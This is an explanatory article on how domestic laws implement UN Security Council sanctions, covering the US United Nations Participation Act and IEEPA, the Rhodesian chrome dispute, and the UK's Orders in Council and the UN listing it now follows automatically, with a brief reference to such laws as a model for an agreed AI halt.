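# Domestic laws that automatically implement UN Security Council sanctions

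## Why a Security Council decision needs a domestic law

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen member states, five of them permanent members with a veto, and it can order every UN member to impose sanctions. Sanctions are measures short of armed force, such as freezing a person's money, refusing them entry at the border, or cutting off the supply of weapons or other trade. In January 2022 the Council had fourteen sanctions regimes in force, whose targets included North Korea, al-Qaida and armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

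The Security Council gives its orders to governments, but the commercial banks holding the money follow the law of the country where they do business. If that law does not forbid a payment, the customer can have it. Many countries therefore keep standing laws that turn Council decisions into rules for banks, exporters and travellers without going back to parliament each time. People often call these laws automatic, though some are much more automatic than others. They are also an obvious model for anyone who wants an AI halt, meaning an internationally agreed order to stop specified AI training or development, to bind companies as soon as governments declare it.

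### Which Council texts bind

The duty to apply Security Council sanctions comes from a treaty, the Charter of the United Nations. In Article 25, members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". Article 41 lets the Council impose sanctions by deciding on measures that do not involve armed force and calling on members to apply them. Its examples range from a partial break in trade or communications to the end of diplomatic relations. Wood and Sthoeger (2022), in *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, read the list as open-ended, so Article 41 can cover measures that nobody imagined in 1945. Before using Article 41, the Council must find, under Article 39, a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

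Article 48 lets the Council require action from all members or only some, and members must carry out its decisions both directly and through the international agencies they belong to. Under Article 103, a Charter obligation prevails over a conflicting obligation in any other international agreement, so a government cannot use a trade treaty with the target as an excuse not to comply. Article 103 does not address conflicts with national constitutions or statutes, and courts have had to decide how to resolve those.

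The Council also makes non-binding recommendations, often in the same document as its decisions. The leading authority on telling them apart is the International Court of Justice's *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971), which dealt with South Africa's refusal to leave Namibia. One objection was that Article 25 covers only enforcement action under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that contains Articles 39 and 41. The Court found no support for this in the Charter. Article 25 refers to the Council's decisions without qualification and is not in Chapter VII. It would also be unnecessary if it covered only enforcement action, since Articles 48 and 49 already make enforcement decisions binding.

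Another objection was that the Council had merely exhorted states. The Court replied that whether a resolution is binding depends on its terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked and any other circumstances that help to settle the question. Applying that test, it held that a paragraph beginning "Calls upon all States" was binding. A binding decision applies to members that voted against it and members with no seat on the Council, but Articles 24 and 25 do not bind states outside the UN.

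Later drafting habits have made it easier to tell which provisions bind. Security Council Report's *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008), a study by an independent group that follows the Council's work, describes a push for any text meant to bind to include an Article 39 finding, the phrase "acting under Chapter VII" and the verb "decides" in the relevant paragraphs. The Chapter VII phrase first entered a resolution in 1968, as a compromise over Southern Rhodesia. None of the three is strictly necessary, and the phrase alone does little to show whether a provision binds. In Resolution 1737 (2006) the Council imposed sanctions on Iran without an express Article 39 finding. Resolution 1803 (2008) tightened them but only called upon states to act on cargo inspections and new public finance for trade with Iran. Security Council Report reads that wording as non-mandatory.

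Governments still disagree about which verbs make a resolution binding. In March 2024 the Council adopted Resolution 2728, which "demands" a ceasefire in Gaza. According to Asia Business Daily's *US "Supports Some Non-Binding Resolutions" vs. China "Binding, Urges Implementation"* (2024), the United States held that the text was not binding because it did not use the word "decides", while China's ambassador insisted that it was. An article on Verfassungsblog (2024), a blog on constitutional law, points out that "demands" is if anything stronger than the "calls upon" of the Namibia case. On the Court's test, that seems the better view. But an official who has to turn a resolution into a domestic order needs to know what each paragraph requires the state to do and what it only permits, and the verb does not always make this clear.

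### States owe the duty, others do the work

Security Council Report concludes that Council decisions bind member states and the UN itself, but finds it uncertain whether they bind regional organisations and non-members. It notes that the Council sometimes addresses individuals and armed groups directly, with unclear legal effects. Banks, in any case, are not parties to the Charter.

Yet sanctions depend almost entirely on action within states. Lohmann and Vorrath (2021), in *International Sanctions*, describe a process in which each member state first adopts a legal act, then mainly private firms carry out checks, and finally violations are penalised. The *Arms Embargo Self-Assessment Tool*, a checklist for governments from the Geneva research centre Small Arms Survey, covers public bodies including customs, visa offices, financial supervisors, police, courts, and the regulators of shipping,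 aviation and the arms trade.

No Security Council resolution gives a customs officer the power to hold a ship, open a container or leave the carrier with the cost. Dutch officials needed those powers under Dutch law when, after a tip-off, customs in Rotterdam seized a ship officially bound for China. The suspect container lay under an aircraft fuselage, and getting it out would delay the shipping company and could damage the fuselage. Customs consulted the foreign ministry, and the minister for foreign trade decided to have the container unloaded anyway. It held a large quantity of vodka, apparently on its way to North Korea. The Dutch legal framework is the Sanctions Law of 1977.

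Firms also need the domestic law to protect themselves. One question on the checklist is whether the state has a legal basis for shielding companies from claims that arise because they complied with sanctions. In a country with no such law, a bank that froze an account based only on a resolution would be refusing to honour its contract with the customer and could well lose in court. The state remains in breach of the Charter until it acts, regardless of its domestic law.

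### Why direct reception of treaties is not enough

In countries where a treaty has no effect in the courts until the legislature enacts it, a Council decision clearly needs a domestic law. Other countries receive treaties directly. *Problems of Interaction Between the International and Domestic Legal Orders* (Owada, 2014) cites Article 28 of the Greek constitution, which makes ratified conventions an integral part of Greek law and ranks them above contrary provisions. Although a Council decision draws its force from a ratified treaty, it does not necessarily bind a Greek bank on the day the Council adopts it.

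Courts usually cannot enforce a Security Council sanctions resolution without a further domestic act. American and Japanese lawyers ask whether a provision is "self-executing", while European courts tend to speak of direct applicability or direct effect. According to a passage that Owada quotes, the test is the same in substance: whether a judge can enforce the provision as it stands or the legislature or executive must act first. A typical sanctions paragraph fails this test because it is addressed to states and rarely creates an offence, fixes a penalty or appoints an authority to grant exceptions. No court can convict an exporter under a sentence that tells governments to prevent exports. Burci, then a lawyer in the UN's legal office, wrote in *Do Economic Sanctions Work?* (1996) that sanctions resolutions are mandatory for all members at once but largely not self-executing, so each state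 has to incorporate them.

The Security Council sometimes explicitly requires states to pass laws. Resolution 1373, adopted days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, required them to make the financing of terrorism a crime. Each state had to define the crime and set the sentences in its own law, and states make different choices. South African courts, for example, can punish breaches of UN arms embargoes with a fine, a prison term of 10 to 25 years, or both.

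A domestic act also has to resolve what the Council left vague, as Burci's examples show. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, many governments could not tell whether the financial paragraph of Resolution 661 obliged them to freeze Iraqi assets abroad, and the Council had to confirm in Resolution 670 that it did. Two years later the Council copied the unclear wording into its sanctions on Yugoslavia, and almost another year passed before it clarified the point. Clauses that barred claims over contracts broken because of sanctions did not specify whether a bank guarantee was suspended or void, and courts in several European countries reached opposite conclusions. These examples are thirty years old and come from sweeping embargoes rather than the narrower measures the Council now prefers, but each state still interprets the text for itself.

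### Names and goods

Those narrower measures come in two kinds, which domestic law treats very differently. List-based measures, such as asset freezes and travel bans, apply to named people and entities, while sectoral measures apply to a kind of trade or activity. Arms embargoes are the most common sectoral measure, and Wood and Sthoeger also mention bans on diamonds, timber and coal, and on luxury goods for North Korea.

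With a list-based measure, the prohibition hardly changes from year to year, but the names on the list often change several times a year. A legislator can therefore write the rule once (nobody may make funds available to a person on the list) and let the names vary. According to Small Arms Survey, Namibia's Prevention and Combating of Terrorist and Proliferation Activities Act of 2014 sets up a system of this kind, in which officials publish the names the Council has designated, issue freezing orders, circulate a domestic sanctions list and tell the sanctions committee what they have done.

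Sectoral measures leave far more to the national authorities. They must turn a phrase like "luxury goods" into a list of products that customs officers can use, and decide who licenses exceptions, whether the ban covers goods in transit, and whether it applies to brokers who never handle the cargo. Ideally, they can do most of this through an existing export-control system with its own lists and licences. Where a country has no such system, copying the resolution into domestic law achieves very little.

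Resolution 1373 requires states to freeze terrorists' assets, but it has no UN list of names, so each state has to decide whose assets to freeze.

### Three designs

The oldest approach is for parliament to pass one general statute, often called a UN act, under which the executive issues an order, regulation or decree for each new resolution. This power can cover goods as well as listed people and organisations, and it leaves ministers room to interpret a vague resolution. However, each resolution is implemented only when ministers act.

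To implement Security Council sanctions, the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, first takes a foreign-policy decision and then adopts a regulation that directly binds people and firms across the Union. Article 48 of the UN Charter allows UN members to carry out Security Council decisions through international bodies they belong to.

The third design is automatic adoption, in which a domestic rule refers to the current UN list, so any change to the list also changes domestic law, as in Switzerland. The design works well for lists of names but does little for restrictions on goods. It also requires the list to be public. According to Burci, sanctions committees in the mid-1990s met in closed session and normally did not release their decisions even to the wider UN membership, so a domestic law could hardly have referred to them.

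### One name, from New York to a bank

Suppose a government wants a financier of al-Qaida added to the UN list. It sends the name to the sanctions committee, which has the same fifteen members as the Council and decides by consensus. Committees commonly circulate a proposal and treat silence by a deadline as agreement, so a single member can hold up a listing by objecting or asking for more time. The implementation lag starts only when the committee decides, but a leak before then gives the target time to move assets.

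When the committee agrees, the UN Secretariat adds the entry to the published list and notifies the members' missions in New York, and the lag begins. If the notice goes out on a Friday afternoon, it is already evening in Europe and night in most of Asia, and many ministries will not open until Monday.

Under an enabling power, the mission then forwards the notice to its foreign ministry, which passes it to whichever department holds the power. Officials there may need to translate the entry, draft an order, find a minister to sign it and wait for the next issue of the official gazette. Each step can take an hour or several weeks. In the European Union, officials in Brussels draft the order instead of the member states' ministries. Automatic adoption removes this whole stage, so the legal delay is close to zero.

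Money may still move after the prohibition binds the bank, because the bank first has to learn of the entry, from its regulator or a commercial screening service, and check it against its customers. Names transliterated from Arabic, or entries without a date of birth, produce false matches, so a compliance officer has to judge whether the account holder is the person listed. The check may miss a company that the financier secretly controls. The bank blocks the account and reports to the authorities only after it confirms a match. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering, wants all this done "without delay", ideally within hours, but a customer with online banking can move money faster than that.

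### What "automatic" can mean

In its weakest sense, "automatic" implementation means that parliament does not have to vote again. Every enabling power is automatic in this sense, though a minister can still delay for a month or decline to act. In a stronger sense, the executive does not have to act either, because the sanctions committee's decision changes domestic law by itself. This removes the delay in the ministry, but also the chance for someone in the country to notice a mistake before the decision takes effect.

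In its strongest sense, "automatic" means that no human takes any step between the listing and the freeze. Software can come near this by reading the UN list and blocking exact matches, but a person still reviews the doubtful ones. This sense describes how banks work more than what the law provides, because a state could have a fully automatic statute and banks that check the list once a month.

A law that adopts sanctions automatically also has to lift them automatically, which drafters can easily overlook. Legal advisers at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, surveyed governments from 2004 for *The implementation of United Nations sanctions and respect for Human Rights*. They asked whether fixed-term sanctions lapse by themselves in domestic law or the state has to repeal them, and whether states incorporate sanctions committees' decisions into domestic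 law. Where removal needs its own order, the assets of a person whom the committee has cleared can stay frozen until an official signs it.

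## The United States: a standing power the President may use

Congress passed the United Nations Participation Act on 20 December 1945, less than two months after the Charter came into force. Section 5 is an enabling power that lets the President turn a Security Council decision into an order binding people and companies in the United States. Violators can be imprisoned. The Act does not require the President to use this power, and for five years in the 1970s American companies openly imported Rhodesian chrome that the Council had told every member to refuse.

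### The wording of section 5

The power is set out in one long sentence, now at section 287c of title 22 of the United States Code, the official collection of federal statutes. OpenJurist's *22 U.S.C. § 287C* reproduces it with its amendments and several of the orders Presidents have issued under it. The sentence begins "Notwithstanding the provisions of any other law", so an order under section 5 prevails over older statutes that allow the trade in question. Congress can still override the order with a newer statute, as it did in 1971.

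The President may act "whenever the United States is called upon by the Security Council" to apply measures that the Council "has decided, pursuant to article 41". Congress took "called upon" from Article 41, so the phrase does not have the weaker sense it often has in resolutions. The word "decided" excludes recommendations. Treaties, General Assembly votes and joint declarations by heads of government also give the President no power under this Act. The Council usually invokes Chapter VII as a whole without citing Article 41, and Presidents have treated that as enough.

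Under section 5, the President "may" implement Security Council sanctions but has no duty or deadline to do so. A President who ignores a binding resolution therefore puts the country in breach of the Charter but does not break this statute.

If the President does act, he may do so only "to the extent necessary to apply such measures". When the Council bans arms sales to a country, for example, section 5 does not support a ban on buying that country's coffee. To go further than the Council, the President needs another statute.

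The President may act "through any agency which he may designate". President Clinton used this power in 1994, when his order on the Rwandan arms embargo also allowed the Secretaries of State and Commerce to use the section 5 powers for any other arms embargo that the Council mandates. Officials can therefore implement those embargoes without the President's signature.

Section 5 covers "economic relations" and "rail, sea, air, postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", wording that Congress took almost word for word from Article 41. Article 41 lists these as examples, but section 5 limits the President's power to them. If the Council adopts any other kind of measure, the President needs another source of authority. Travel bans routinely require this because immigration law governs who may enter the country.

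The relations must also be between, on one side, a foreign country, one of its nationals or any person in it and, on the other, the United States or anyone under its jurisdiction. The sentence then adds "or involving any property subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". A broad reading of those words could cover dealings between two Americans over American property, which would matter a great deal to anyone hoping to use the Act against AI training inside the country. A narrower reading covers foreigners who deal with each other through assets in the United States, such as a dollar account in New York. The narrower reading fits a sanctions statute much better, and a court would be more likely to adopt it.

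Anyone who wilfully breaks an order under section 5 faces a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Congress set those maximums in 2010. The copy on the Treasury sanctions office's site, OFAC's *United Nations Participation Act*, has the older maximums of $10,000 and ten years, and a clause on forfeiting ships and cargo that the 2010 law deleted. The text in Counsel Stack's *Economic and communication sanctions pursuant to United Nations Security Council Resolution*, which is current through Public Law 119-99, has the higher figures.

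### From a resolution to a Treasury listing

*The implementation of United Nations sanctions* (2012), a survey by the Council of Europe committee CAHDI, includes the US government's September 2012 account of its procedure. According to that account, an asset freeze starts with an Executive Order, a directive that the President signs and that has the force of law where a statute supports it. The President can name targets in the order and authorises an agency, normally the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), to name more. OFAC puts the names on its list of Specially Designated Nationals. American banks must block the property of people on that list, whether or not the banks check the UN's list.

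A new name on the UN list does not automatically bind American banks. The US government told CAHDI that when a sanctions committee adds someone, it takes "appropriate steps" so that OFAC can add the name too. If an order for that regime is already in force, OFAC can do this without going back to the President. Otherwise, the President must sign one first. Either way, American officials make a second decision under American criteria, and listed people have challenged those decisions in US courts, mostly without success.

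The first step, issuing an order, can take days or months. Clinton signed the Rwandan arms embargo nine days after the Council adopted Resolution 918. The first order on Rhodesia took 20 days and the second took two months. The Council ordered a ban on rough diamonds from Sierra Leone in July 2000, but the United States did not impose it until January 2001. All four were sectoral measures, and an order that only freezes the assets of a few named people should be easier to draft.

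To impose a travel ban, the President can issue a proclamation under section 212(f) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which lets him suspend the entry of a class of foreigners. Otherwise, officials revoke any visa the target holds and refuse the next application on the legal ground that fits best, using foreign policy if no other ground fits. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, which licenses exports of military goods, implements arms embargoes by refusing licences. It also grants the exceptions.

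Lifting sanctions typically also requires a further act. The President would probably have to revoke the order behind an asset freeze, and the directorate has to publish a notice that an arms embargo has ended.

### Why Presidents also cite IEEPA

Most of these orders also rest on the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (1977), known as IEEPA. To use it, the President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. He can then block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest. He must consult Congress beforehand whenever possible, report his reasons to it immediately, and report again at least every six months. Section 5 has none of these requirements, since the Council's decision takes the place of a declared emergency.

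IEEPA does not depend on the Council, so it covers the parts of an order that go beyond the resolution. The American case against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi resident on the Treasury's list, rested partly on his links to Hamas, which the relevant UN committee has never listed. IEEPA is also easier to enforce. Section 5 punishes only wilful violations, through the criminal courts, whereas under IEEPA the government can impose a civil penalty without proving intent. The statutory maximum for that penalty, before adjustments for inflation, is $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Under IEEPA, a firm that follows an order discharges its obligation to its customer, and nobody is liable in court for acting in good faith reliance on the order. Section 5 has no such clause, so a bank that froze an account under it alone would have a weaker defence if the customer sued.

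The 1945 Act has one large advantage in return. Congress put four exemptions into IEEPA, and the President may not regulate the exempt activities even indirectly:

- personal communications that do not transfer anything of value;
- donations of food, clothing, medicine and similar articles to relieve suffering, unless the President finds, for example, that they would seriously impair his response to the emergency;
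- information and informational materials "regardless of format or medium of transmission", from films to news feeds, except for items under certain export controls;
- transactions that ordinarily go with travel, such as paying for a hotel.

Section 5 has no exemptions. TURBOFAC's *United Nations Participation Act of 1945* (1945), a commentary for compliance lawyers, reports that when an order rests partly on the 1945 Act, OFAC has generally treated activities exempt under IEEPA as forbidden, at least if the prohibition can be traced to the 1945 Act. This is a commercial service's account of official practice, not a court ruling, but the wording of IEEPA supports it. The exemptions limit only the authority that the President has "by this section", not his powers under other statutes.

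Citing both statutes therefore gives a President the reach of each, but Presidents do not always cite both. Clinton's Rwandan order relied on section 5 and two export-control statutes and did not mention IEEPA.

### The tariff ruling

A U.S. Supreme Court decision in February 2026 clarified how far courts will let a President stretch wording of this kind. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on almost every trading partner, relying on IEEPA's power to "regulate . . . importation". In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government could not identify any statute in which the power to regulate included the power to tax. The majority read the verbs around "regulate", such as "block" and "prohibit", as separate actions a President might take to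 sanction foreigners or control Americans who trade with them, none of which involved raising revenue.

The ruling does not affect ordinary sanctions. The majority cited the ban on diamonds from Sierra Leone, which Clinton had ordered to carry out a Council resolution, as a proper use of IEEPA. The Court also declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. Section 5 also uses the verb "regulate", so a President who responded to a Council embargo with a tariff on the target's goods would very probably lose in court. But section 5 also uses the verb "prohibit", and the Council normally orders prohibitions.

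Whether courts must read every such power narrowly is less settled. Chief Justice Roberts, with Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, applied the "major questions" doctrine, under which the executive needs clear words from Congress before it can claim a power of vast economic or political importance. They refused to exempt emergency statutes. They also refused to exempt foreign affairs, but mainly because the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone, which is not true of everything a President does abroad. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the doctrine unnecessary and reached the same result by ordinary reading, so no majority has endorsed it for sanctions laws. For the three who applied it, one point against the tariffs was that no President had used IEEPA to impose any in nearly fifty years. On that reasoning, decades of asset freezes and arms embargoes would help a President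 who orders another, but not a President who finds a new use for section 5.

### Rhodesian chrome

Section 5 was tested hardest over Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. In November 1965 the colony's white minority government declared independence from Britain without providing for representation of the black majority. *Implementation of Economic Sanctions Against Rhodesia* (Staats, 1977), a report by the head of Congress's audit office, recounts that the Council adopted Resolution 232 in December 1966. The resolution banned imports of Rhodesian chrome, tobacco, copper, asbestos and several other products, along with sales to Rhodesia of arms, aircraft, vehicles and oil. The United States voted for it. President Johnson's Executive Order 11322 of January 1967 essentially repeated the resolution and divided enforcement among departments. In May 1968 the Council extended the ban to nearly all trade, and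 in July Johnson followed with Order 11419.

Until then, the system worked as Congress had designed it in 1945. But sanctions shut out Rhodesian chrome ore, which is used to make stainless steel, and in 1970 the Soviet Union supplied 60 per cent of America's metallurgical chromite. In 1971 Congress added the Byrd Amendment, named after Senator Harry F. Byrd Jr. of Virginia, to a military procurement bill. It barred the President, "notwithstanding any other provision of law", from restricting imports of a strategic material from a non-Communist country while the United States allowed imports of the same material from Communist ones. The text did not mention Rhodesia or the UN. Supporters presented it as a way to reduce dependence on Soviet ore, and companies that stood to gain, including Union Carbide, lobbied for it.

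President Nixon signed the bill in November 1971, and OFAC, at his direction, issued a general licence for the imports. WordDisk's *Byrd Amendment (1971)*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, values the chrome, nickel and asbestos that arrived in 1972 at $13.3 million. The rest of the embargo stayed in force. OFAC's rules did not let Americans returning from Rhodesia bring home souvenirs, and in 1978 a federal court in California decided *United States v. Eight (8) Rhodesian Stone Statues*.

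The Council responded in February 1972 with a resolution declaring such laws contrary to states' obligations. By then, opponents of the amendment had sued to invalidate it. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Diggs v. Schultz Historic Case* describes the suit, brought on behalf of the Congressional Black Caucus, Zimbabwean exiles and others against Treasury Secretary George Shultz and the importing companies. The lead plaintiff, Charles Diggs, was a congressman whom Rhodesia had refused to admit.

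In *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the plaintiffs but held that they had standing to sue. The trial judge had thought that their real quarrel was with Rhodesia. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that the embargo existed to help people like the exiles and that a member state that weakened it injured them directly.

On the merits, the plaintiffs did not seriously dispute that Congress can override a treaty. They argued that the President could still keep the embargo under the Byrd Amendment, either by also banning chrome from Communist countries or by taking chrome off the list of strategic materials. Since courts prefer to read statutes consistently with treaties, they said, the court should require him to choose one. The judges would not force either option on him, because both depended on foreign policy and defence.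 They also did not think Congress had meant to leave him a way to keep the embargo, since every member who voted had known that the purpose was to detach the country from the boycott "in blatant disregard of our treaty undertakings". The plaintiffs also argued that the Charter is more than an ordinary treaty, so Congress could escape a Council decision only by leaving the UN. The court found no evidence that the United States had joined on those terms. The judges concluded that if Congress chooses to denounce a treaty, the other branches can do nothing about it.

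That left Congress to repeal the amendment, which took more than four years. On 25 September 1975, the day of a House debate on repeal, Representative Ichord complained of "hypocrisy" and commended a pamphlet in which stainless-steel producers argued for keeping the amendment (Congressional Record, 1975). The repeal bill failed. A White House memorandum from that November shows President Ford's staff checking whether they could revive the issue and persuade members to switch their votes (Connor and Friedersdorf, 1975, in *Rhodesian Chrome*).

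Public Law 95-12 fixed this on 18 March 1977, two months into Jimmy Carter's presidency. It added a sentence to section 5 under which the President may enforce any order applying Council measures against Southern Rhodesia "notwithstanding the provisions of any other law". Because Rhodesian chrome could still have entered the country in steel from other countries, the law also required importers of steel products containing chromium to have a certificate of origin from the producing country's government. The President could exempt shipments already at sea, and could suspend the whole law if that would help negotiations towards majority rule.

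Staats noted that this cancelled the Byrd Amendment's effect on Rhodesia. The change applied only to Rhodesia, however. Congress did not provide that section 5 orders always prevail over later statutes, and such a rule could not have stopped a later Congress from changing the law. Congress pressed against the sanctions again in August 1979, ordering them to end by 15 November unless the President found that ending them was against the national interest. In November it declared that the country should have unlimited access to Rhodesian strategic materials. Carter revoked the orders on 16 December, as Rhodesia returned to British control for a transition to majority rule. The Council ended the sanctions five days later.

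The sanctions had other gaps besides the Byrd Amendment. Staats found that the departments in charge had given enforcement a low priority. OFAC's investigative division had three people, and between 1967 and early 1977 the office investigated 72 suspected violations. Americans could lawfully visit Rhodesia as tourists. Many white Rhodesians held a second nationality, which made the ban on their entry hard to apply, and goods could pass through South Africa, where a secrecy law kept the records closed. Staats's auditors could not judge how well American companies had complied, partly because agencies refused them access to files.

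### Resolutions that courts will not enforce

In the chrome case, the President had issued orders under section 5 and Congress had overridden part of them. Diggs and others also brought a case in which the President had never issued an order. They sued to stop American officials from dealing with the government of South Africa, which was still occupying Namibia, over imports of Namibian sealskins. The first ruling, the *District Court for the District of Columbia Decision in Diggs v. Dent* (1975), concerned Resolutions 276 and 301. In its Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice had held part of Resolution 276 binding.

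The plaintiffs lost again on appeal, in *Diggs v. Richardson* (1976). The judges held that even if the resolution bound the United States, which they did not decide, private citizens could not enforce it in an American court unless Congress or the President had first given it effect. The Council had addressed the resolution to governments, given individuals no rights, and left foreign policy questions that judges are badly placed to answer. This is the self-execution test again, and it makes the word "may" in section 5 decisive, because private citizens cannot enforce the sanctions in court if the President does not sign an order.

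## The United Kingdom: from Orders in Council to automatic listing

Britain passed its own enabling law on 15 April 1946, just under four months after Congress passed the United Nations Participation Act. It has since used all three main designs. Ministers first made a separate order for each resolution, then left most asset freezes to the European Union, and since the end of 2020 have relied on regulations that follow the UN list without further action in London.

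### Orders in Council

The *United Nations Act 1946* has one operative section, which allows the monarch to make an Order in Council when the Security Council, under Article 41, calls on the British government to apply measures that give effect to a Council decision. An Order in Council is legislation that ministers draft and the monarch approves at a meeting of the Privy Council. The Order may contain whatever "appears to Him necessary or expedient" for applying the measures effectively, including rules for arresting, trying and punishing offenders.

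The British power is broader than the American one. The President may act only to the extent necessary, while "expedient" lets a British government add provisions that make a measure easier to enforce, and "appears" makes the government's own judgement the test. The British section also covers any kind of Article 41 measure, whereas the American law is limited to economic relations and communications, and it sets no maximum sentence. Both laws use the word "may", so neither the President nor the monarch has a duty to act.

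After an Order is made, ministers must lay it before Parliament (deposit a copy there), but neither House votes on it and the Act does not let either House annul it. The original text of the *United Nations Act, 1946* also exempted these Orders from a Victorian statute that required departments to give public notice of certain rules before making them.

A parliamentary vote could not have released Britain from its obligations under the Charter, which was a fair argument for making Orders without one. But Orders often contained choices that the Council had left to each state, and Parliament had no vote on those either. International Law Group's *UN security council resolutions (domestic enforcement of)* names two Orders from 2006, one on terrorism and one on al-Qaida and the Taliban. The Supreme Court struck down the first and part of the second in *Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010). The 1946 Act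 is still in force, although ministers now implement UN sanctions under a newer statute.

### Waiting for Brussels

While Britain belonged to the EU, most UN asset freezes applied to British banks through EU regulations. These bound the banks directly, and ministers only had to add British offences and penalties. They did this under the European Communities Act 1972, which normally capped prison sentences for new offences at two years. Parliament raised the cap to seven years for financial sanctions in the *Policing and Crime Act 2017*.

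Relying on EU regulations saved a lot of drafting but delayed the effect of new UN listings in British law. Until the EU added a newly listed person to its own regulation, a London bank usually had no legal ground for refusing to pay that person. Parliament addressed the delay in the 2017 Act, under headings that begin "Avoidance of delay". The time limits in those provisions suggest that ministers expected the EU to need up to a month, or two at worst.

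One remedy, for new resolutions, let the Treasury make temporary regulations under sections 152 and 153 to freeze the assets of people the UN had named and stop others from making funds available to them. The regulations expired when the matching EU regulation came into force, or on a fixed day no more than 30 days after the Security Council adopted the resolution. The Treasury could extend that deadline once, to at most 60 days after adoption. Either House could annul the regulations.

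The other remedy, in sections 154 and 155, automatically adopted new names under existing resolutions. Once the Treasury had made regulations linking a UN resolution to the corresponding EU regulation, no further UK action was needed. If the UN named a person under a linked resolution and the EU had not yet listed him, British law treated him as listed by the EU from the moment of the UN's decision. The whole EU regulation then applied to him, so banks did not have to learn a second set of rules. This temporary listing ended on the day the EU listed him, or after 30 days if it did not. The Treasury could not extend it, so if the EU took five weeks, he could have used his money in the few days before the EU listed him.

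The Treasury made *The United Nations and European Union Financial Sanctions (Linking) Regulations 2017* and laid them before Parliament on 28 March, and they came into force on 1 April. They consist mostly of a table, in which one entry pairs Resolution 1907 on Eritrea with Council Regulation 667/2010. Each reference covers the text "as varied or supplemented from time to time". The Treasury foresaw no impact on business and did not carry out an impact assessment.

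The stopgap covered only financial sanctions, so arms embargoes and travel bans depended on other laws. It also made sense only while the UK had to wait for the EU to update its list. Parliament repealed sections 152 to 156 with effect from May 2021, five months after British regulations replaced the EU's.

### Regulations to meet a UN obligation

The replacement is the *Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018*. Section 1 lets the Secretary of State or the Treasury make sanctions regulations when they consider it appropriate for complying with a "UN obligation", which means any obligation Britain has under a Security Council resolution. They can also make regulations to comply with other international agreements, or for nine other purposes, such as national security or human rights. Section 5 of the American Act allows neither, since it can be used only to carry out the Council's decisions.

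The Act describes financial, immigration, trade, aircraft and shipping sanctions in detail, and section 8 allows any other prohibition or requirement that a minister considers appropriate for complying with a UN obligation. Ministers can also create criminal offences punishable by up to ten years in prison. Couvée's *UK Ministers Lose Parliamentary Support for Unilateral Sanctions Powers* reported that the House of Lords voted by 209 to 192 to remove this power from the bill, but section 17 of the Act as passed includes it. Section 44 protects firms and others from civil liability for acts they reasonably believed the regulations required.

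Ministers can choose whether to make regulations. But if they make them to carry out measures against people the UN names, under section 13 the regulations "must provide" for every person whom the Council or one of its committees has named "for the time being", even if a minister thinks the committee was wrong to name someone. The regulations may do this by referring to a UN document as it changes, which makes automatic adoption easy.

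A UN listing takes effect in Britain without any British finding against the person. When Britain sanctions someone on its own initiative, the minister must normally have reasonable grounds to suspect that the person was involved in an activity the regulations specify, and must give reasons. An urgent procedure lets the minister rely instead, for 56 days and then for another 56, on the fact that the United States, the EU, Australia or Canada has already sanctioned the person.

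### How a UN name becomes a British designation

The clearest example is *The ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida (United Nations Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019*. Ministers made them on 5 March 2019, but the prohibitions came into force only on 31 December 2020, when EU law stopped applying. Under regulation 4, their purpose is to comply with the asset freeze and arms embargo in Resolution 2368. Regulation 5 makes "each person for the time being named" on the UN's ISIL and al-Qaida list a designated person.

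When the sanctions committee adds someone to that list, they immediately become a designated person in the UK. This requires no minister's signature and no notice in London. Regulation 8 then forbids anyone in the UK, and any UK national or company abroad, to deal with the listed person's funds. "Deal" includes moving or using the money, letting someone have access to it, and managing a portfolio. The ban also covers companies that the listed person controls or in which they hold more than half of the shares or votes, even if the UN has not named those companies.

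A bank that pays him at ten that evening does not necessarily commit an offence. Regulation 8 applies only if the bank "knows, or has reasonable cause to suspect" that the funds belong to a designated person. The legal implementation lag is zero, but in a criminal case the practical lag lasts until a careful bank would have learned of the listing. Civil fines can be stricter, because Parliament amended the Act in 2023 to let regulations allow fines regardless of what the person fined knew.

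Regulation 5 also makes delisting automatic. When the committee removes a name, the person is no longer "named" and the British freeze ends at once, without the separate order that other systems need.

The arms embargo in the same regulations uses the UN list to determine who may not receive military goods, and a schedule of Britain's own Export Control Order 2008, again in its current version, to define those goods. Ministers can easily define the goods this way because Britain already had a detailed list for export licensing. Britain applies the travel ban in Resolution 2368 through immigration law, not through these regulations.

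Ministers have used almost the same wording for other UN regimes. Better Regulation's *Designation of persons named by or under UN Security Council Resolutions* reproduces the provision in the North Korea regulations, which refers to people named under paragraph 8(d) of Resolution 1718. The Yemen regulations contain a parallel provision for Resolution 2140.

### Parliament, ministers and courts as checks

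Parliament has more say over sanctions than it had in 1946, but only slightly more where the UN is involved. Under the "made negative" procedure, regulations that implement UN sanctions take effect when ministers choose and stay in force unless Parliament rejects them. The Hansard Society's *What role does the UK Parliament play in sanctioning an individual* explains that sanctions for Britain's own purposes usually lapse unless Parliament approves them within 28 days of their being made. Parliament does not vote before the sanctions take effect in either case. For example, ministers made the UK Government's *Global Irregular Migration and Trafficking in Persons Sanctions Regulations 2025*, a regime unconnected to the UN, on 21 July 2025 and brought them into force two days later.

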